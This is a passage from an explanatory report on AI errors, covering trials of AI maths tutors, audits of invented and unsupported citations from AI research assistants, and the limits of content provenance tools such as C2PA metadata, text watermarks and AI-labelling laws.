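A study published in December 2026 found that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than individual lessons from a person, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. A Chinese newspaper report on the study, 中国科学报's *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), adds that AI may have helped students keep trying at hard problems but did less to help them master those problems or to reduce stress. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled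 to give high-quality feedback.

These trials show that a tutor can improve learning despite occasional errors, especially when it is given checked material and a teacher is involved. They are much weaker evidence that an unsupervised tutor would help in a subject like law, where SmartTest made many more mistakes.

### What a provider would have to measure

To find out how often an AI tutor misleads pupils, its provider would need subject experts to check a random sample of the messages pupils receive, including those nobody has reported. A benchmark score does not show this. Measuring a low error rate requires a large sample. Even if experts found no errors in 3,000 messages, the provider could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.1%.

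Besides false statements about the subject, the experts should look for cases where the tutor misreads a pupil's work, accepts a correct answer that the pupil reached by faulty reasoning, or rejects a correct answer. Jill Barshay, who wrote the KQED article, had to type a correct algebra answer three times before Khan Academy's chatbot accepted it. The provider would also need to record how serious each error was, partly because that may affect whether it counts as an incident.

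The next step is to measure what pupils do after the tutor makes an error. The provider could compare the later answers of pupils who saw the error with those of similar pupils who received correct help on the same topic. A trial that reports only average scores would probably miss the harm from these errors. In the earlier example, a tutor that misled pupils on one topic in 50 lowered their average by 0.7 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial with 600 pupils in each group has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, four times the effect.

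The provider would still need a randomised trial to measure learning overall. Pupils should take the test without AI, since Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* reports that gains can weaken or disappear when students lose AI support. The control group should receive whatever help pupils would otherwise get. A test of the wider curriculum weeks later would be more informative than one similar question straight after a session, as the Star Maths results show. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the registration of that trial, notes that most published evaluations rely on user satisfaction or short laboratory tasks.

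Averages can also hide harm to particular groups, so the trial should report results by prior knowledge, first language and sex. It should record how much time pupils spend on reading, homework and class activities, because the Maryland results suggest that a tutor can displace other work.

A provider that changes its model every few months would need to repeat at least some of these measurements. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes one way to do this, with quick randomised trials run by practitioners. The trials tested Medly, an AI tutor that gives feedback on written exam answers, in biology, chemistry and physics courses for 14-to-16-year-olds in the UK.

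Results from a supervised tutor may not apply once the supervision ends. In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI writes to them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong. A pupil who believes a false explanation may show no sign of a problem, so Eedi will need to check ordinary conversations as well as flagged ones.

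## AI research assistants: invented references and unsupported citations

AI research assistants search for literature, summarise it and write reports with references. Readers can use the references to check these reports, provided the sources exist and contain what the assistant attributes to them.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a Nature feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), gives the example of an AI-generated reference to a 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session interventions for mental health. There is no such article, and the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, leads nowhere. But Schleider has published with both Abel and Weisz, the journal is real, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs.

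A reference may give wrong details for a real source. A paper from the 2021 IJCAI conference cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced this reference to a real paper by the same authors at the same conference, with a much longer and differently worded title. The error predates ChatGPT, so a wrong detail is weak evidence that an author used AI.

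Finally, a real source with correct details may not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a report says that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real trial that measured only blood pressure. The reference is accurate, so only someone who reads the trial will notice the problem.

| Failure | How to test for it | What a link checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Search for the title in scholarly databases and on the web | An invented title with a working link to some other paper |
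| The details are wrong | Compare each detail with the publisher's record | Everything except a wrong link that leads nowhere |
| The source does not support the claim | Read the source and compare it with the claim | Everything |

The first two failures can be hard to tell apart. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that an article in a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as Nature and had the wrong DOI. One of the article's authors told Nature that it was a "corrupted citation" that a language model had suggested. One audit might count such a reference as invented and another as a real source with errors.

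### Reference lists and bibliographic records

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Software searched for each title and marked the reference invalid if no title it found was more than 90% similar. Half of the 331,809 references were invalid. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Hunyuan-A13B, a model from Tencent. These 2025 models all now have successors.

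The task encouraged models to invent references, because a model that could recall only 12 relevant papers still had to list 20 or 30. The share of invalid references also rose with the claimed publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Models have little to recall about recent papers because these appear less often in training data, if at all.

Web search made no consistent difference. This is weak evidence about products built around search, because the researchers accessed every model through one outside service and always paired search with a prompt to reason step by step.

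They also asked the models, with search switched on, to judge whether each of 100 references was valid. Half were invalid. Accuracy averaged 38%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the test, such as replies that gave no usable verdict, so the score probably understates the models' ability.

In a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues, which Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on three mental health disorders. It invented nearly 20% of the 176 references, and 45% of the real ones contained errors, often in the DOI, so only about 44% of all references were both real and free of errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models with search may do better.

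Another way to test models is to ask them for the details of a real paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave the models each paper's title and first author or authors, and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a common file format for references. All three models could search the web.

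Each entry had about eight checkable fields, such as the year, journal and page numbers. The models got 84% of the fields right, but only 51% of entries were right in every field. If errors had been spread at random, about 23% of entries would have been fully correct, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the entries. One reason is that a model sometimes finds the record of the wrong paper and copies several details from it. The most common fault was a missing field (10% of fields), and 2% of fields contained invented information.

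Accuracy was 93% for famous papers, 82% for rarely cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. On the recent papers, Gemini got 83% of fields right, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude. The models searched for nearly every paper, so Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that they rely heavily on memory even when search is available.

The best remedy was to take the details from a database. The researchers had each model write an entry and then, in a separate step, revise it against an official record that ordinary software had fetched. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 51% to 78%.

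### Links and claims in deep research reports

"Deep research" tools run many searches and write a long report with links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether these links work. When a link was dead, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not.

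By this test, ten models and tools from 2024 and 2025 invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research tool had the highest rate, 13.3%, and averaged 113 links per report, or about 15 invented links in a typical report. OpenAI's tool averaged 41 links per report, of which 3.5%, or one or two, were invented. Most of its dead links were stale, which suggests it had found real pages through an out-of-date index.

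Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative, partly because they excluded pages that block automated visitors. But the rates could be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

In a separate test on expert questions in 32 fields, medicine and healthcare had more dead links than most other fields. There, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead.

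Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave these three models a tool for checking links, known dead links fell below 1% in their final answers. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

Working links do not solve the third failure. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports. Software extracted each sentence and its link and fetched the page. A model grader then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

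| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost all the links in GPT-5.4's reports worked, but more than half of the claims failed the last test. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored well below Opus 4.5.

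The last column counts a claim as a failure if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the grader uncertain, so the failures can include true statements with the wrong link. The software also applied each link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so general background written before a cited fact could fail too. The true share of misleading citations is probably lower than the table's figures, though these choices are unlikely to explain all of the failures.

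*DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit, found that AI search products often cite an irrelevant source even when another source in their list supports the statement. This helps explain why only 12.5% of statements in GPT-5's deep research reports were unsupported in that audit. Readers could have confirmed some of the wrongly cited statements by checking the other listed sources.

A longer search does not necessarily produce a more reliable report. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. For GPT-5.4, 33 percentage points of the drop came between 2 and 10 tool calls. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine, but they tested only two models this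 way.

### Search tools for scholars and lawyers

Specialised academic search tools can prevent invented references almost entirely. Aaron Tay, a data services head at Singapore Management University's library, explains a typical design. The tool retrieves papers from a scholarly index and gives each one a label. The language model cites papers by label in its answer, and ordinary code rejects any label that does not match a retrieved paper. The code then adds the full references from the index, so the model never writes a title or DOI itself.

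Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. Software matched 93 of them, including 14 with minor errors, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. All seven turned out to be real works with faulty records. Finding no invented references in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but there is good reason to expect a much lower rate because these tools cite papers retrieved from an index. The model can still misreport a paper it has retrieved, and the tool would pass on any fake paper in the index.

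Legal research tools also draw on collections of real documents. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often, but some vendors had advertised their tools' citations as "hallucination-free".

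The researchers ran these tests in 2024, so the rates cannot be used to judge today's products. The distinction between invented references and unsupported citations still matters, because a vendor can truthfully say that every case its tool cites exists even when some of those cases do not support the tool's answer.

### An audit of 111 million references

Tests of models do not show how many bad references reach published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The method has four stages:

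1. Software looks up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This leaves 4.9% of references without a match.
2. A language model removes items that are probably not academic references, such as websites, which lowers the unmatched share to 2.33%. Software then extracts the remaining titles more carefully and searches again, leaving 1.54%.
3. Software looks up the rest on Google Scholar. It accepts a reference if it finds a clear match or if several papers cite the same title.
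4. The researchers compare the final unmatched share with its level before language models came into wide use. They treat the earlier level as ordinary error and the excess as invented references.

If 50 out of every 10,000 references had no match before 2023 and 90 had none in 2025, the audit would estimate that 40 per 10,000, or 0.4%, were invented in 2025. It could not prove that any particular reference was invented, because the unmatched group also includes misprints and obscure but real works.

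| Collection | Estimated invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, had by far the highest rate of invented references. PubMed Central had nearly two thirds of the total because it is so large. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025.

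Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to 10% of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few bad suggestions and that wholly fabricated papers are a small part of the problem.

The evidence that language models caused most of the increase is indirect but fairly strong. The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. It also rose more in fields and papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. Some of the excess could have other causes, such as delays in adding the newest papers to databases, but the researchers got similar results when they tried other assumptions.

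The audit compares only titles, so it covers only the first of the three failures. A real title with the wrong authors passes, as does a real paper that does not support the claim. The audit can also miss an invented title that several authors have copied, because the third stage accepts titles that several papers cite. Authors do copy wrong titles. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on AugMix, an image-recognition method, in 16 conference papers.

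Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of references to non-existent works pass arXiv's moderation, based on a comparison of accepted papers with 30,981 rejected manuscripts. The rate of such references was 4.5 times as high in the rejected manuscripts, although moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Moderators probably reject these manuscripts for other faults that careless authors also make.

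Zhao and colleagues also located the published versions in PubMed Central of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They report that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after publication. The figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it does not measure everything that journals catch. It may also be slightly too high if some of the references were real works missing from the databases, since editors had no reason to remove those.

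### Other counts of invented references

Many news reports in May 2026 gave a different figure, including Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The figure comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and other co-authors (2026). They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the 2.5 million papers they searched in PubMed Central. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

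These rates are much lower than Zhao's for the same collection. Papers there have about 51 references on average, so Zhao's 0.27% implies about 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about one per 200 papers at the end of 2025, probably mainly because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed gives to each article in its index. They did not count invented references without one. They estimated that 91% of the references they called fabricated really were, but they did not estimate how many they missed, so their rate is best read as a minimum.

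The Lancet audit identifies individual references, which Zhao's cannot do. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes one example, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. Topaz and colleagues also found patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, so careless chatbot use is not the only possible cause.

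Audits of computer science conferences also disagree, partly because they define the error differently. Xu and colleagues searched papers from eight AI and security conferences and checked every suspicious title by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 1.6% of the 2025 papers, up from an average of 0.9% in the previous five years. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. They also count references with a real title but a substantially wrong author list, which Xu's title check would miss.

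*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

### Why tests and audits give such different rates

In tests of reference lists, models often invent tens of percent of the references, while the rates in Zhao's audit are all below 2%. These rates have different denominators because tests count only references that a model wrote, while audits count every reference in a paper, including those the authors found themselves or copied from earlier work.

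Authors also remove some invented references before they submit. Suppose a model supplies 10% of the references in a set of papers, 20% of those are invented, and authors remove 80% of the invented ones. The invented share of all references is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, about the rate on arXiv. These inputs are illustrative, and other combinations would give the same result.

The tasks also differ. Many tests require a long list of references from memory, while a researcher may ask for one well-known paper or use a search tool. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in real use. Test rates are more relevant to someone about to paste a model's reference list into a paper, while audit rates are more relevant to someone reading a published paper.

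### Checks and penalties

Peer reviewers rarely catch these errors. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 42% of authors admitted copying BibTeX entries without checking them. The 94 usable replies came from volunteers, so the percentages are rough. Conferences and publishers have therefore begun to check references with software.

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, worked with the detection company GPTZero to screen submissions for 2026. According to Naddaf and Quill, the software checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The organisers rejected those in which they confirmed an invented reference, but did not say how many there were. ICLR also rejects papers that use language models extensively without disclosing it.

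GPTZero was also the source for a January report in Fortune (2026) about invented references in accepted NeurIPS papers. The company sells screening for such references, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but the independent audits of NeurIPS papers also found invented references.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went further with its 2026 conference by rejecting papers it had already accepted. Its final checks found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. After experts confirmed each case, ACL rejected the papers, whether a person or a model had written the references. It later required the authors to go through the normal resubmission process.

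Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv will ban authors for one year if they submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media reports that his examples of such evidence include invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. After the ban, authors must get new papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before submitting them to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that this requirement applies in some cases and typically ends after three such papers.

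The volume of submissions makes careful checks harder. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, arXiv temporarily tightened its limits on submissions per author while it improves its moderation tools.

Journal publishers have less uniform rules. Springer Nature told Nature that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper or ask for a revision if the errors don't affect its conclusions, and Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and does not let the authors resubmit those papers.

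Editors also disagree about how to handle papers they have already published. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argue that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Springer Nature allows a correction if the authors can document how the error occurred and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. The dental journal that miscited Cabanac issued a correction. Retraction Watch also quotes the view that misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution should judge, not the journal.

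Automated checks are cheap but need human review. Russinovich and colleagues' software cost about four US cents per paper in one scan. But when Xu and colleagues reviewed the 2,530 references their own software had flagged, they found only 29% were invalid, and the review took 16 people about a month. In Nature's investigation, reporters examined the 100 most suspicious papers out of more than 4,000 from 2025. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, but the references in another 22 were genuine. A conference that rejected papers based only on the software's results would wrongly reject many of them.

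These checks mainly test whether sources exist. ACL holds authors responsible for confirming that each source is real and relevant, but its final check tested only whether the sources existed. An author who takes every reference from a database can pass such a check even if some of the cited papers do not support the text.

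## What content provenance can and cannot show

Content provenance concerns the origin and history of content, while checking a reference shows whether the cited source exists. Several laws now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. These marks can help readers learn that a text came from an AI system, but they do not show whether the text is accurate, because confabulated and accurate texts carry the same mark.

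### The records NIST describes

In an appendix to its profile, NIST names four main ways to track the origin of content: metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and human authentication. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the model's developer, the date and any later edits. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself. NIST does not explain human authentication in the appendix, but it presumably means a person vouches for the content.

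A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a finished file and stores in a database. An investigator can later compute the code of a suspicious file and look for a close match. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, but it works only if somebody stored the original's fingerprint. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), considers fingerprints useful for manual investigations but too costly at scale and not reliable enough for high-confidence checks.

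NIST also suggests that organisations record where their training data came from, partly to find out whether AI-generated data has caused a performance problem. These records could help explain some confabulations. If a model keeps naming Sydney as Australia's capital, its developer could check whether the training text contained that mistake. But a list of datasets does not show which document led to a particular answer.

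### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose records are known as Content Credentials. For a PDF report, the process works like this:

1. The software that creates the report writes statements about it, called assertions. One might state that a generative AI system produced the text on a certain date.
2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character.
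3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a private key. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls the signed package a manifest.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If both checks succeed, nobody has changed the report since the signing. The software also looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

Anyone can remove the metadata, for instance by taking a screenshot, and some platforms strip it from uploads. The standard therefore allows a watermark or fingerprint to point to a stored copy of the manifest. Adding a manifest is optional, so a missing one proves nothing about the content's origin.

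Plain text is harder to sign because, unlike PDFs and Office documents, it has no place for metadata. The standard now includes a way to write the manifest in invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally change the appearance of the character before them. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters survive copying and pasting.

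In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a note for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that using these characters to embed metadata breaks Unicode's rules. A short script can easily delete the characters, and retyping the text also removes them.

### A watermark in the choice of words

A statistical watermark slightly changes how the software chooses among words the model might have used anyway, without adding any characters to the text. Google has used one called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would carry one based on the same method, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday report in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

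SynthID-Text draws several candidates for each token and runs a tournament between them. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a value that looks random, and the candidate with the higher value wins. The real system uses many rounds, but one round between two candidates with values of 0 or 1 shows the idea.

If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a value of 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only when both candidates do. If the model is almost certain of the next token, the two candidates are usually the same token, which has a value of 1 only half the time. If the candidates differ at half of the steps, about 62.5% of the tokens in the text will have a value of 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key.

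Anyone with the key can recompute the values and test whether there are too many 1s. *TextSeal* (2026) uses this formula:

z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

S is the sum of the values and N is the number of tokens. In unmarked text, the values have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, both 0.5 in this example.

| Text | Tokens | Sum of values | Expected without a watermark | z | Chance of a z this high without a watermark |
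|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI text | 64 | 40 | 32 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Long AI text | 256 | 160 | 128 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| The long text after a paraphrase | 256 | 136 | 128 | 1.0 | 16% |

If the examiner accepts false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts, z must be above 2.33, so the test detects the watermark only in the untouched long text. In the last row, the paraphrase left the watermark intact in a quarter of the tokens. The other tokens have a 1 half the time, as in unmarked text.

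The watermark is weak where the model has few plausible next words, as in code. Android Authority's *How Claude watermarks text* gives Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Principia" can only be followed by "Mathematica". The watermark can be stronger in an invented date, because many dates are plausible, but the test needs a long passage and so cannot identify a single guess.

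### Misses, false alarms and paraphrases

No public tool can test the watermarks in Claude or Gemini, so researchers measure open-source versions on open-weight models. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. For code, the AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than chance (0.5). Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

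In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) ran a smaller test of whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. They generated 30 texts with each of three watermarks and had a small language model paraphrase them. Two of the watermarks, KGW and Unigram, are older methods that favor tokens from a secret list.

| Watermark | Detected before paraphrasing | Still detected after paraphrasing, if detected before | False alarms on paraphrased human text |
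|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 20% | 1 of 59 paraphrases | 5.4% |
| KGW | 30% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Unigram | 17% | 0 of 41 | 0% |

These figures are imprecise because the 59 SynthID-Text paraphrases came from only six original texts. The detector classed the other 24 originals as "uncertain", not as unmarked. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger study, WaterPark, in which the detection rate for SynthID-Text was 99.8% on untouched text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. Estimated detection rates for untouched text therefore range from 20% to nearly 100%. Text length, model, watermark settings and detection threshold all affect the result, so no single error rate applies to all AI watermarks.

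Paraphrasing weakens newer methods too. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing reduced detection of its watermark to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, with false alarms on at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark. Better detectors can recover some of the loss. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a new detector found 64% of watermarked texts at the heaviest level of paraphrasing, compared with 24% for a standard one. The paraphrases at that level were poor, however.

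Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens for a watermark. A watermarked model wrote 100 of them, and people wrote the rest. At a detection rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag 57 of the AI essays, miss the other 43, and wrongly flag nine human essays. It would also miss any essay from a model with a different watermark or none.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release that a person drafted and Claude only cleaned up or translated could carry an AI mark. The risk depends on how much Claude rewrites. When Claude proofreads, only its corrections carry the watermark, so a few changed commas would rarely trigger a detector, but a full translation easily could. Nemecek and colleagues found little published evidence on error rates for texts that mix human and AI writing. Anthropic promised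 a public detection service in August, but outsiders would still need its threshold and error rates to interpret a positive result.

### Four texts and what their marks reveal

Even a perfect provenance detector would not find confabulations. C2PA's own explainer states that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is true, and Young and colleagues make the same point. If four reports about a blood pressure drug circulated as signed PDFs and every provenance test worked perfectly, the results would still not show whether the reports' claims about the drug were true.

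| Report | Watermark | Signature | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI report | Present | Valid | Accurate |
| AI report | Present | Valid | Falsely states that the drug halves the risk of stroke |
| Human report | Absent | Valid | Makes the same false statement |
| AI report issued by a clinic | Present | Valid, names the clinic | Cites a trial that never took place |

A provenance check gives the same result for the first two reports. Readers would lose an accurate report if they rejected all AI text and accept a false one if they trusted all unmarked text.

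The clinic's report may be the most misleading, because some readers will assume a valid signature means somebody checked the references. The signature shows only that the clinic issued this exact file, which is useful if the clinic later claims the file was forged. But if a reader deletes the invented trial, the corrected file will fail the signature check until somebody signs it again.

A text's origin can be weak evidence of its accuracy. If 10% of AI reports and 5% of human reports contained an invented reference, learning that a report came from an AI system would be a reason to check it more carefully, though most AI reports would contain none. Provenance is more informative for photographs, because a secure signature from a camera is evidence that the camera recorded the scene. A signature on a text provides no comparable link to the events it describes.

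People can also use the marks to deceive. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. For example, someone could have a chatbot reword a genuine complaint, then point to the watermark to discredit the complaint.

### How labels change belief

Most readers will see a label such as "AI-generated" and never run a detector themselves. Experiments show that some people treat the label as a judgment of whether the content is true.

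Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, and participants judged whether the claim was true. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The approximate changes below compare the two groups that saw labels with the one that didn't, and are derived from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

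| Image | Claim | Change in correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | About 3 percentage points higher |
| AI-generated | True | About 5 points lower |
| Human-made | False | About 3 points lower |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but made them doubt true claims with AI images and believe more false claims with human-made images. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images, so those posts were less natural than the rest.

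Studies of labels on AI-written text have had mixed results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes toward the policies, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

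*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of UK adults rated an article as less accurate when it had an AI label. Perhaps readers judge policy arguments on their merits but rely more on the source when an article reports facts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a study of news headlines in which Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels reduced trust in true headlines as well as false ones, which does not help readers find the errors.

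### Marking laws

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that day, and since 2 December to older ones. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gave older systems the extra four months.

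Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Usercentrics, a privacy software company, notes that text is exempt if a person reviews it before publication. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the duties to disclose deepfakes and chatbots had no grace period. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

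About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the law. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the company applies its marks worldwide, so the law also affects users outside Europe.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the Act covers publicly accessible services with more than one million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free public detection tool. These duties do not cover text, so they do not apply to a chatbot's written confabulations. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, large online platforms must also check for provenance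 data starting in January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden disclosures in new products starting in 2028.

None of these marking duties concerns accuracy, so a company can comply by marking its answers as AI-generated even if they are false. The EU's exemption for human review comes closest, since a reviewer may catch errors, but it removes the duty to disclose and does not require the text to be correct. Article 15 of the AI Act does require an appropriate level of accuracy, but only from high-risk systems, such as those that grade students. For those systems, the duty begins in December 2027.

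### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Content provenance is less useful against confabulation than attribution, which links a claim to evidence, or a log of what the system retrieved and read.

Attribution is most useful when it points to a specific passage rather than a whole page. Suppose a chatbot writes that Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and displays the sentence it relied on: "The footbridge opened in 1928." A reader can spot the error in seconds. Most readers would not check if the chatbot gave only a link to a long local history. Ordinary software can also check that the quoted sentence appears on the page, which catches invented quotations.

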